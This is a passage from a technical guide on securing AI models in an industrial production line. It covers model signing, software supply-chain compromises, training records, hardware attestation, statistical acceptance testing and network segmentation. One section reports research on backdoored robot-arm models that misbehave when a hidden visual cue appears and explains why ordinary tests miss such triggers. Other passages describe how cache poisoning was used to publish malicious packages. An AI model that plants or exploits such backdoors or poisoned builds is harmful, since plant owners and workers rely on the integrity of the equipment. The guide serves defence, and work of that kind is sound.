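Supplier A's signature covers the whole package, but it will be valid even if supplier A packed the wrong model. A separate signature from whoever trained the model closes part of this gap. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main open standard for such signatures. The signing tool hashes every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights and the configuration, and signs the list of hashes. The signature is stored in its own file, so the signer does not have to repackage the model. Verification fails if any listed file has been replaced.

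A company can sign with its existing certificates or with a plain key. OpenSSF recommends a third option, Sigstore, which does not require the signer to keep a key. The signer logs in to an account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature. This removes the risk of storing a key for years, but anyone who takes over the account or the build process can also sign.

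OpenSSF released the first version of its tool in April 2025, and added support for hardware security keys in version 1.1 that October. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. The best-known user is the chip maker NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To verify a model, a buyer downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool, which is sensible given what has happened to other packages from the same source. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models automatically as their authors upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes that work as an experiment.

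For now, the owner or the integrator has to build the signature check into the installation procedure. Maruseac suggests that frameworks such as PyTorch might one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails.

Retraining also makes a model's origin harder to verify. If supplier A retrains a signed NVIDIA model on photographs of gears, the weights change and NVIDIA's signature no longer matches them. Supplier A has to sign the result, and the owner has to trust supplier A's claim about which model it started from. The planned version 2 is meant to collect signed statements about a model's history in one file, including statements that one model is a compressed form of another. The working group had not settled the format by July. One proposal put each statement on its own line, which would let someone remove an awkward statement by deleting its line.

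### Signatures in the PLCnext Store

Phoenix Contact, a German maker of automation equipment, runs an app store for its PLCnext controllers. PLCnext Store's *Signing PLCnext Control Function Extensions and PLCnext Control Solutions* describes how apps are signed. A developer creates a private key and asks the store for a certificate. The store fills in the company details, so a developer cannot obtain a certificate in another firm's name just by typing that name into the request. The developer then signs the app and uploads it, and the store adds its own signature.

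By default, a controller with firmware 2026.0 LTS or later installs only apps that carry both signatures. Its management page then shows one of three results for each app.

| Status on the controller | Meaning | What the plant owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature valid | The signature is correct | Continue with the other checks |
| Signature invalid | The signature does not check out, through a signing mistake or a later change | Remove the app and ask the supplier |
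| Signature not available | The app has no signature | Find out who installed it, and how |

Firmware older than 2026.0 does not check app signatures, so two controllers of the same model can handle the same tampered app differently. Users can also switch the check off for testing and may forget to switch it back on. The store creates its signature automatically after the upload, so the signature does not mean that anyone at Phoenix Contact has examined the app.

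### Compromised packages from 2024 to 2026

Ultralytics is a Python package for recognising objects in images, and a supplier could easily use it to build a crack detector. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these versions were available for more than 12 hours.

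PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public site from which most Python developers install packages. Its *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how an attacker published malicious releases of one project there. The attacker first planted malicious files in a cache that the project's build system reused to save time. The project's genuine release process then built the malicious code into the package, and the package's build record correctly named that process. For a second round of releases, the attacker used an old upload password that nobody had revoked, and those releases had no build record.

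Users discovered the attack by other means. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that people noticed differences between the published package and the project's public source code, and that one user complained of a processor running at 100%.

A similar attack happened on a larger scale in May 2026. The build system for TanStack, a family of tools for web developers, ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. An attacker used this to put malicious files in the build system's cache, waited for a genuine release to load them, and took the temporary publishing credential from the build computer's memory. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, and outside researchers spotted them within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm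 Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's maintainers admitted that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not broken some tests.

All 84 had valid build records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity said the records met SLSA Level 3. SLSA disputes this, and it is the better authority on its own levels. The records were genuine, but the build system that produced them met only Level 2. The isolation that Level 3 requires would have prevented the cache poisoning.

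The malware spread by stealing developers' credentials and soon reached the French AI company Mistral. The attack produced a fake version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package, which Mistral (2026) traced to a developer's infected device. On Linux, which many edge devices run, the package started stealing credentials as soon as a program loaded it. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project's source code contained no version 2.4.6 and that its release process had never run for that version.

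| Release | How the attacker published it | What the build record would have told a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first round | Through the genuine release process, with a poisoned cache | Nothing wrong |
| Ultralytics, second round | With an old upload password | No record |
| TanStack | From within the genuine release process, with a stolen temporary credential | Nothing wrong |
| Mistral 2.4.6 | Outside the normal process | No matching source version or release run |

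A buyer who insisted on a matching build record would have refused two of these and installed the other two. Independent rebuilding, in which another company builds the package from the same source on its own computers, might have caught those two. A difference between the results is a sign of tampering. Rebuilding works for code, but training a model twice rarely produces exactly the same weights, so it is much less useful for the model inside application A.

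Waiting before installing new releases also helps. When attackers first compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, people downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. It recommends pinning every package to an exact hash and ignoring releases newer than, for example, three days, except for urgent security fixes. A three-day delay is nearly always acceptable for a new image library on a gear line.

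Later attacks show how little a plant can rely on a supplier's internal procedures or on the software appearing to work. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder used one engineer's account to start the release and another's to approve it, so a rule that two people must agree to every release did not stop the attack. The intruder used a third engineer's account to delete the records. In November, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that these versions stole credentials whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. The toolkit worked as usual, so testing its functions would not have revealed the theft.

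These attackers wanted credentials or computing time, and none seems to have tried to change a model's predictions. The danger to the gear line is indirect, because credentials stolen from supplier A's developers could let someone else sign and release application A. Attackers have already tampered with tools that such developers use to train models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the makers of PyTorch Lightning, a training framework, found that published versions contained malicious code that appeared to collect credentials.

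### Recording how a model was trained

Build records usually describe how software was built from source code. For a model, the owner also wants to know which data and settings produced the weights. Developers normally record this themselves, and readers have to trust them. In AIBoMGen, an experimental platform from Ghent University, the training system generates the record instead.

A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but cannot run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, then calculates hashes of all inputs and outputs, including the finished model and its test results, and links them in a signed statement. It also produces a signed AI bill of materials. Anyone who later receives the model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the statement. If supplier A had trained on one set of photographs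 and declared another, the hash of the declared set would not match the one in the statement.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Training took 13 seconds for five passes through the data and 231 seconds for a hundred. Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds however long the training ran, which is about 3% of the total for the shortest job and under 0.2% for the longest. The record was also small compared with the model and the data. The paper reports that the platform reliably detected changes to the files. Its evaluation of threats is mostly a reasoned list of possible attacks and defences, so it is weaker evidence of how well the platform would resist a determined intruder.

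The platform's restrictions matter more than its overhead. It handles only classification and regression (sorting items into classes and predicting numbers) in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and only through approved procedures. Suppliers with their own training code, probably including most suppliers of crack detectors, could not use it as it stands. One key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge them all. The record ends when training does, so it does not cover later conversion or installation. The platform also accepts poisoned data if they are in the right form. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept, not a system for production use, but a supplier could adopt the central idea by having a separate system calculate and sign the hashes as soon as training ends.

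### Checking what the device is running

All these checks happen before installation, so they can't detect an intruder replacing the model on the edge device later. Verifying the signature again on the device helps against a clumsy intruder, but one who controls the operating system can make the check report any model as valid.

Attestation gets around this by having separate hardware vouch for the software. Many newer industrial computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps its own keys. When the device starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before starting it and sends that hash to the chip. The chip does not simply store it. It combines it with the value it already holds:

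**new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and the order in which they start, and a malicious program that starts later cannot erase the record that it started. To check the device, a server in the plant sends it a random number. The chip signs the random number together with the final value, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the value with the one it expects for approved software. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier valid response.

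The owner should ask whether the sequence includes the applications and their models. Often it covers only the firmware and the operating system, so swapping a model doesn't change the value. Even a complete sequence shows only what the device loaded, and an intruder may have altered it in memory since then. Every legitimate update also changes the expected value, so somebody has to keep the server's list current. Otherwise the server will raise false alarms that staff learn to ignore.

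Protected execution guards against changes in memory. The processor sets aside a region, often called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system cannot read or alter. If application A ran there, an intruder with full control of the rest of the device could still stop it or feed it false pictures, but should not be able to change its model. This also protects the supplier, because nobody at the plant can copy the weights. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two systems that use such hardware during training: Atlas, which uses Intel's version to log both training and later use, and AICert, which uses a TPM to tie a model's weights to its training data and settings. The researchers chose not to rely on protected execution themselves, citing its cost, its dependence on particular hardware and a history of side-channel weaknesses, which let an attacker deduce secrets from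 signs such as timing.

Older edge devices may have no security chip, no measured start-up and no protected memory. A firmware update can sometimes add signature checks, as it did on PLCnext controllers, but it cannot add a missing processor feature. Plants keep hardware for decades, so many owners will need another way to check their software. During a maintenance stop, an engineer can connect the device's storage to a trusted computer, calculate the hashes there and compare them with those of the approved package. This is slow and leaves weeks between checks, but it does not rely on measurements made by a device that may be compromised. On the gear line, A and B need strong assurance, so it would make sense to run them on a newer device and keep the older hardware for less critical software.

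### A valid signature on the wrong model

Suppose a specialist company trains the crack detector for supplier A and records its hash, which begins with 7c1e. An intruder on supplier A's build server replaces the file with a model that misses many more cracks and has a hash beginning with 94ab. The build server packs this model into application A, and supplier A signs the package without noticing the change. As before, the companies and numbers are invented.

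| Check | Does it reveal the swap? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the package | No | Supplier A calculated it after the swap |
| Supplier A's signature and certificate | No | Both are genuine |
| Build record | Usually not | It names the right server and process; it helps only if it lists the model's hash and the owner knows the right one |
| Bill of materials | Only if the list has the trainer's hash | A list made from the finished package would say 94ab |
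| Scan of code and files | Probably not | The false model contains only numbers |
| Trainer's own signature on the model | Yes | It fits 7c1e and not 94ab |
| Signed training record | Yes | It gives 7c1e as the result of training |
| Attestation by the edge device | No | The device runs exactly what supplier A signed |

The trainer's signature and the training record can reveal the swap because they were created before it, outside supplier A's build server. The owner should get the trainer's public key directly from the trainer and refuse any package without the trainer's signature. Otherwise the intruder can leave the signature out, and the installation program may treat its absence as normal.

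Suppliers often compress a model or convert it to another format so that it runs faster on an edge device. This changes the file's hash, so a genuine version of application A would also fail the comparison with 7c1e. Supplier A would then need to convert the model on a separate, well-protected computer that first verifies the trainer's signature and then signs a statement giving both hashes. The statement would prove very little if the supplier converted the model on the build server that the intruder controls.

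The outcome also depends on when the tampering happened. If someone at the training company had mislabelled the photographs, or taught the model to pass any gear on a specially marked tray, the company would have signed the bad model. Every hash in the table would then match, and the owner would have to look for the fault by checking how the application judges real gears.

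## Testing how the application behaves, alone and in the chain

The owner has to run a correctly signed crack detector to find out how well it judges real gears, starting where a mistake does no harm. CISA advises owners to test first on equipment set up for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. For a chain that will adjust a furnace, it makes sense to divide this testing into six stages.

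### Six stages before full control

| Stage | What it can reveal | What justifies moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier's results | Whether the application has worked under similar conditions | Steel, lighting and defects close enough to the plant's to make a trial worthwhile |
| 2. Replay of recorded data | Errors on the plant's own gears | Error rates within the contract's limits in the most recent months |
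| 3. Simulated controller | How the applications affect one another over time, including under faults | No fault on the test list pushes the simulated furnace out of its safe range |
| 4. Real hardware outside production | Delays, lost messages, incompatible versions | Messages arrive in time with every application running |
| 5. Operation alongside production, without authority to act | What the chain would do with today's gears | Its proposals agree with independent measurements for an agreed number of shifts |
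| 6. Limited authority | How the gears respond to the chain's own decisions | An agreed number of shifts without a serious error |

Reviewing the supplier's test results involves only reading. CISA suggests asking what those tests depended on, such as a particular operating-system version or protocol, because the plant may use a different one.

In a replay, application A classifies photographs that the plant has already taken, and an engineer compares the results with the true condition of the gears. The plant's inspection records may not be accurate enough for this comparison. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) cites research in which human inspectors missed up to 25% of certain types of defect, so at least two people should examine the gears in the test set. CISA warns against exposing production data on test systems, and these photographs are production data.

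The replay should run in date order, because a model that passes on data from its training period can fail on later data. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) shows this for circuit-board inspection, where cameras raise many false alarms and a model can clear some of them before a person has to look. The researchers, who work at Siemens, wanted a model that cleared at least 40% of the false alarms and let through no more than 1% of the real defects. They trained several models on part of the older half of the data and tested them on a random sample from the same half. Two models met both targets on average over ten training runs. In the newer half, which the researchers divided into five periods, one of these models let through 5% to 9% of the defects and the other 10% to 15%. Both still cleared roughly 40% or more of the false alarms in every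 period, so a plant that tracked only the workload would not have noticed the missed defects.

The integrator tests the furnace loop by connecting application B to a virtual controller and a mathematical model of the furnace. A replay cannot test this loop because the recorded gears were produced at the recorded temperature and stay the same whatever B decides. In the simulation, the furnace responds to B's setpoint, and B receives the resulting defect rate an hour later. The integrator can also simulate faults that nobody would cause on a real furnace.

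These results depend on how closely the model resembles the furnace. *FactoryNet* (2026), a large collection of recordings from industrial machines, gives some idea of how much this matters. It uses AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks faulty cases above sound ones, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. A fault detector trained in an uncalibrated simulation scored 61% on the motor current of a real robot arm. After the researchers adjusted the simulation to match one fault on that arm, the score was 91% to 98%. They trained a detector rather than testing a controller, and calibrated for only that fault. Even so, an engineer should check that the simulated furnace reproduces several recorded temperature changes before relying on it.

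The fourth stage uses the real camera, edge device and controller, with no furnace attached. All three applications should run at once, because they compete for processing time. The camera matters because, as *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) points out, compression and image processing change what a model receives. The paper cites an experiment on mobile devices in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on at least one type of device. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model can also produce different results on different processors because they round numbers differently. This stage therefore needs the same type of edge device as the production line.

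While A and B run alongside production, they receive live data, but B's proposals go into a log and operators control the furnace as before. Because no proposal takes effect, B may propose the same 2-degree cut every ten minutes. The engineer should give B the furnace's actual setpoint each time and judge each proposal separately.

B may then change the real setpoint, perhaps by no more than 3 degrees and only while an engineer is watching. Operators will probably reject some of its decisions. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes AI control at one company's polymer plants, where the rejection rate at one site was 23% over six months. That figure comes from the company's own dashboards and covers only 15 control policies. In an early deployment, some setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and conventional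 control took over without interrupting production. The gear plant's operators should write down why they reject a change, because they may have noticed something missing from the test list.

### Accuracy at a new site or after a process change

Good results at another plant are weak evidence that an application will work well at this one. *Computer Vision-Based Steel Surface Defect Detection*, a survey of inspection models, warns that their performance often falls markedly when they move to a different industrial environment. Plants differ in lighting, materials, surface cleanliness, production processes and standards for what counts as a defect. A model can seem wrong when it is following another plant's standards, so the owner should define what counts as a crack before counting errors.

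*Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026) describes an extreme case in which developers trained a model to recognise milling tools from catalogue photographs, so they had a working system before they had any factory pictures. The model was right about 56% of the time on the factory's own images, but replacing manual inspection would require more than 99% accuracy. Converting the pictures to greyscale helped most, because the model had learned to rely on the catalogue's colours. Supplier A's sample photographs could mislead a model in the same way if they all came from one well-lit workshop.

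Baitieva and colleagues, from the car-parts maker Valeo and from Intel, measured how well models performed after noise, blur, shadows and shifts in colour and perspective were added to pictures from three inspection datasets. The best model's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. Real changes in lighting, background and camera angle had less effect on a separate set of pictures of aircraft-engine blades. The best model's score there fell only from 84.8% to 81.8%, although another model's fell by 17 points. The artificial changes may have been harsher than most factories would see, but they are easy to make. The owner of the gear line can get a more realistic test by smearing oil on a spare lens and photographing the same gears through it.

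A model can also become less accurate when the process changes, even if the camera stays in place. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict weld quality from electric current and voltage, using joints in which one metal sheet overlaps another. Without retraining, the model got progressively worse over 53 successive batches with new settings and joint types. Measuring this decline was expensive because a weld has to be cut open to determine its true quality. A hardness test can similarly mark or spoil a gear, so a plant may be tempted to keep using old test results after changing its steel.

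Moving a model between machines can be harder still. Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (2026), in *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*, trained a forecasting model on one computer-controlled milling machine and tested it on another that had only 10 of the first machine's 17 sensor channels. The model did better than a forecast of no change but explained only about 1% of the variation in the second machine's signals. Rescaling each stretch of input by its own average and spread made the model perform as well as standard forecasting methods, but made its uncertainty estimates much worse. An owner who adapts a model to a new machine should therefore test its confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

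Suppliers may answer that they tested on machines the model had never seen. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026) ran such a test properly in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*. They had data from 72 machines in nine factories and kept 15 machines for the final test, where their model caught about 80% of the cases in which a fault would follow within 30 days. But the training machines came from the same factories as the test machines, and they state that the result does not establish how the model would perform at a new site. The owner of the gear line should ask whether supplier A's test included a whole plant that had supplied no training data.

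### How many trials a claim needs

If an application fails in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is 5% or less, a clean run would be surprising, and the owner can rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open is therefore:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

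| Failures during the test | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

Perfect scores on small tests are common and prove little. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) presents an inspection system for steel surfaces that decided 33 test cases by itself, all correctly, and sent the rest to a person. The paper gives a 95% interval for its accuracy of 89.43% to 100%, so the system could still be wrong in about one in ten such cases. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), real defects were so scarce that the test set had only 24 images, eight of each type. A model that recognised all eight examples of one type could still miss up to 31% of such defects.

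The owner has to decide what counts as a failure before the test starts. On the gear line, A's contract allows it to miss 5% of cracks, so nobody expects a run without misses. The rule suits rarer and more serious events, such as a shift in which the chain would have moved the furnace more than 10 degrees from where it should be. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the owner needs 299 clean shifts, which take about 100 days alongside production at three shifts a day. That is tolerable, but a claim of below 0.1% would take two years and nine months, and supplier A would probably have replaced its model by then. Even a rate below 1% leaves room for about 11 bad shifts a year, and in the invented example one bad shift can produce 3,000 soft gears.

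Repeating the test until the chain passes defeats the test's purpose. A chain that fails in exactly 1% of shifts has a 5% chance of completing 299 shifts without a failure. If the supplier makes a small change after each failed attempt and starts again, the chain has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts even if none of the changes improve it. The owner should report every attempt and withhold the test photographs from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model to them. Bouaziz and colleagues took a similar precaution by freezing their model, code and settings before the confirmatory test on the second machine.

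### Why 3,000 gears may count as 100

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but trials on gears from one shift are not. The gears are made of the same steel and pass under the same lamp and lens. If A handles the first gear correctly, it will probably handle the next thousand correctly too, and a film of oil can make it wrong about many at once.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If *m* gears come from one shift and the correlation between A's errors on any two of them is ρ, they are worth about

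**m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent gears for estimating an error rate. With a correlation of only 0.01, 3,000 gears from one shift are worth about 97. The number can never exceed 100, however many gears the owner photographs that day. The same 3,000 gears spread over ten shifts, with different steel and freshly cleaned lenses, are worth about 750.

Test results can be misleadingly good when the test data closely resembles the training data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, trained models to recognise bearing faults from vibrations. They then tested each model, without retraining it, on new recordings of bearings used in training and on recordings of unfamiliar bearings. On one dataset, the AUROC was 99% to 100% for the familiar bearings and 54% to 77% for the unfamiliar ones. On a second dataset, it fell from nearly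 100% to about 64%. On a third, which had more varied bearings, the gap was only 3 to 6 points. The models had partly learned to recognise individual bearings instead of faults. In addition, one test set of up to 240 segments came from just 24 recordings, so many segments were nearly the same.

Supplier A could make this mistake without noticing. If it trains on photographs from the gear line in May and tests on other photographs from May, many of the gears in both sets will come from the same batches of steel. Keeping whole batches out of training and testing on those avoids this. Bouaziz and colleagues were equally strict in their statistics and treated the second machine's 1.5 million rows of data as seven independent runs.

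### Finding enough cracked gears

Since one gear in a hundred is cracked, 1,000 gears taken at random include only about ten cracked ones. Finding the 400 cracked gears in the sample contract would mean checking about 40,000 gears, or four days' output, and somebody would have to inspect every one by another method. Taking cracked gears from A's reject bin instead would ruin the test, because the bin contains only cracks that A has already found, so A's measured detection rate would come out near 100%.

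The owner can search where cracks are more likely, such as in batches that ran hot, and inspect all of those gears independently. The owner can also overheat a few hundred gears on purpose, though the resulting cracks may look different from natural ones. The test set should cover each kind of crack separately, since A can have a high average detection rate and still miss nearly every crack of one kind. According to Baitieva and colleagues, a real production line can have more than 20 types of defect, while most recent research datasets have four or five. Even showing that A misses fewer than 10% of each type takes 29 defective parts per type with no misses, or 580 parts for 20 types.

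The owner also has to weight the error rates from such a test set by how common cracked and sound gears are in production. *Comparison of Deep Transfer Learning Against Contrastive Learning in Industrial Quality Applications* used 30 defective and 30 sound coils, although about 99% of coils in production may be sound. One model raised false alarms on 6.7% of the sound coils, and the paper calculates from this that about 6.7% of production would need a second look. But the model raised only two false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Sound parts are easy to get, so a plant has little reason to test so few of them.

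### Feeding B faulty values

The integrator can test what B does when A is wrong by altering A's messages on their way to B in the simulated plant, as in the experiment with the simulated car. Each trial simulates a day based on a different recorded day, and the integrator runs it twice, once with correct values and once with a fault.

In this invented test, the fault affects both of A's outputs, the defect rate that B reads and the count of good gears that C reads. B errs if its setpoint at the end of the day is more than 4 degrees from what a furnace engineer who knew the true crack rate would choose. C errs if its steel order is off by more than the steel needed for 100 gears.

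| Fault in A's output | Days tested | Days on which B erred | Days on which C erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| Wrong: false alarms on 5% of sound gears | 200 | 184 (92%) | 190 (95%) |
| Late by an extra hour | 200 | 88 (44%) | 6 (3%) |
| Missing | 200 | 12 (6%) | 200 (100%) |
| Rescaled by a factor of 100 | 200 | 194 (97%) | 200 (100%) |

On a few days B received a wrong value but lowered the setpoint correctly by luck, because the furnace really was too hot. B handles missing values well because it holds the last setpoint. C treats a missing count as zero good gears and orders far too much steel. Supplier C can fix this in an afternoon, but tests with complete data would never have revealed it.

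These results give an estimate of *b*, the share of B's outputs that are wrong when its input is wrong. The average depends on how often each fault occurs. Suppose that 70% of A's faults on this line are wrong values, 15% are late, 10% are missing and 5% are rescaled. Then:

**b = 0.70 × 92% + 0.15 × 44% + 0.10 × 6% + 0.05 × 97% ≈ 76%**

If A's output is wrong on 2% of days, B will be wrong on about 2.5%. Giving the four faults equal weight would have put *b* at only 60%. The weights should come from A's record on the real line, but if faults occur on 2% of days, 100 days of operation alongside production will yield only about two examples. The weights will be little more than informed guesses for a long time, so the integrator should report the result for each fault as well as the average. For a deliberate attack, the relevant figure is the highest, 97%.

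The formula for *b* assumes a single earlier application, but C reads from both A and B. So C's errors are best counted directly, as in the table, by introducing the fault at A and running the whole chain.

The integrator can also vary the size of the fault by feeding B rates of 3.0%, 3.5%, 4% and so on when the correct rate is 2.93%, and note where B starts to err. This gives the owner a limit for A's error based on the furnace rather than on supplier A's convenience. The delays should also vary from message to message, since a steady delay is easier for B to handle. After each fault ends, the integrator should log how long the setpoint takes to return to normal, because gears may keep coming out soft until it does.

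Realistic scaling errors are easy to find. When Bouaziz and colleagues combined the records of their two milling machines, they found that one stored power in watts and the other in kilowatts. Feed rates were in millimetres per second on one and millimetres per minute on the other, and spindle speeds were in degrees per second and revolutions per minute. The values differed by factors of 1,000, 60 and 6, respectively. An operator would probably notice a thousandfold error, but could blame a sixfold change in a defect rate on a bad batch of steel. Bouaziz and colleagues confirmed the spindle's units by comparing the logged speed with how fast its position changed, and an integrator can do similar checks wherever two measurements describe the same thing.

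### Why a new application needs new chain tests

Suppose supplier A delivers a better model, which finds 96% of cracks instead of 95% and raises false alarms on 1% of sound gears instead of 2%. On an ordinary day with 100 cracked gears, it flags 96 of them and 99 sound ones, so the defect rate falls from 2.93% to 1.95%.

B still uses 2.93% as the normal rate. It responds to the lower rate as if the furnace were too cool, raising the temperature until the rate is back at 2.93%. With the new model, that happens only when about 203 gears a day are cracked. Switching to the better detector has therefore doubled the number of cracked gears, and the detector misses about eight of them a day, where the old one missed five. Supplier A's tests would show an improvement, and B's behaviour has not changed.

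Some of the earlier evidence still applies. B will respond to a rate of 5.9% as it did before, provided the rate still means the same thing. But the chain's overall error rate, the mix of faults behind *b* and the usual range of B's input apply only to the old pair. Even less of the evidence would apply if B were replaced, since nearly every entry in the fault table describes B's behaviour or its effect on C. A new camera or a faster edge device can also invalidate some of the evidence, because it can change the values or their timing even when every model stays the same.

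### What acceptance tests can and cannot exclude

Ordinary trials are a poor way to find deliberate manipulation. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of manipulated models on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. The models turned camera images into movements for sorting objects by colour and packing parts. The researchers ran each task on each arm ten times under ordinary conditions and ten times with a particular cue in the camera's view.

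| Arm and task | Ordinary runs that succeeded | Runs with the cue that failed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, packing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, packing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A buyer who saw only the ordinary runs would have had little reason to be suspicious. The wrong movements also stayed within the arms' physical limits, so checks on speed or force alone would probably not have stopped them.

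The researchers tried two defences on the sorting task, with five runs for each version. After further training on clean examples, the arm still failed on cue in three or four of the five runs and never completed the proper task. With a filter that cleaned the camera images during operation, it failed on cue once and completed the task five times, but the paper does not explain why these counts add up to six for five runs. The filter slowed the work only slightly on an industrial edge computer, from 32 cycles in ten minutes to 29. The researchers call the study preliminary and acknowledge that some kinds of cue would get past the filter. Five successes in five runs are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

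More ordinary trials would not have helped much. If a cue appeared by chance on one gear in 100,000, a test of 2,995 random gears would have only a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who controls when the cue appears can keep it out of the test. The owner can try obvious cues, such as marks on the tray, stickers or tools left in view, but there are far too many possible cues to test them all. Evidence about who trained the model, and on what data, would be more useful here than testing another thousand gears.

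Acceptance tests are much better at excluding common failures under known conditions. If the gear line's chain runs for 299 varied shifts without a serious error, the owner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar shifts would have one. The acceptance record should state what "similar" covers, including the application versions, the type of edge device, the steel grades, the dates and the faults that the integrator tried. It should also list conditions that nobody tested. If a duller steel grade arrives in June and the record covers only the old grade, the owner should return B to proposing setpoints until there is a test result for the new grade.

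## Limiting what an application can reach and what its output can do

No acceptance test finds every fault or hidden trigger, so the plant owner should also set up the line to limit the harm a bad application can do. Restricting connections stops an intruder in application A from reaching the furnace controller or the purchasing software. Checking outputs limits the damage from a wrong value, whether an intruder or a film of oil caused it.

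### Zones and conduits

Under IEC 62443, owners should group equipment and software with the same security needs into zones. All traffic between zones goes through controlled connections called conduits. A firewall or similar device on each conduit allows only the traffic the owner has listed. On the gear line, A with its camera, B, the furnace controller, C and the gas cut-off could each have their own zone.

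| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Application A | Application B | Defect rate |
| Application A | Application C | Count of good gears |
| Application B | Furnace controller | Requested setpoint |
| Furnace controller | Application C and operator screens | Actual setpoint and temperature |
| Application C | Purchasing software | Steel orders |
| Application A | Staging server, then supplier A | Photographs that the owner has released |

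C now gets the setpoint from the controller instead of from B, because the controller may reject B's request. No conduit leads from A to the controller or the gas cut-off. An intruder who takes over A can therefore no longer reach the furnace directly, but can still send B a false defect rate.

A firewall rule that lets B communicate with the controller over the usual industrial protocol may also let B change any value in the controller, or even load a new program. The owner therefore needs to restrict access in the controller as well as on the network.

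### Separating applications on one edge device

When two applications run on the same edge device, their messages to each other never cross a network firewall. The usual way to separate them is to put each in a container with its own files and processes. However, containers share the operating system's kernel, and a flaw there can let an intruder in one container reach the others. Virtual machines give each application its own operating system but use more memory. Running the applications on separate devices isolates them best, but the plant must then buy and maintain another computer.

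Each application also needs its own identity, with as few permissions as possible. The message bus should let A publish only the defect rate and the count of good gears, and let B read the rate and publish a requested setpoint. A new subscriber then needs a new permission, so the integrator can review the ranking before another machine starts to depend on A's count. CISA adds that logs should record an AI system under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an engineer investigating a batch of soft gears may find only that "operator" lowered the temperature.

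Siemens' *Industrial Edge* (2020), the security manual for the company's edge platform, shows how the work of limiting what applications can reach and what their output can do is split between the platform and the customer.

| | What the platform provides | What it leaves to the plant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Containers with only the privileges they need, which the operator can accept or deny | Whether the software in the container is trustworthy |
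| Messages | Encrypted web access; credentials for the Databus | Encryption between applications and between devices |
| Networks | At least two physical network ports; no routing between the IT and OT networks | Firewalls, malware protection and the security of the internal network |
| Controllers | Read-only access by default | Any write access, and any damage it causes |

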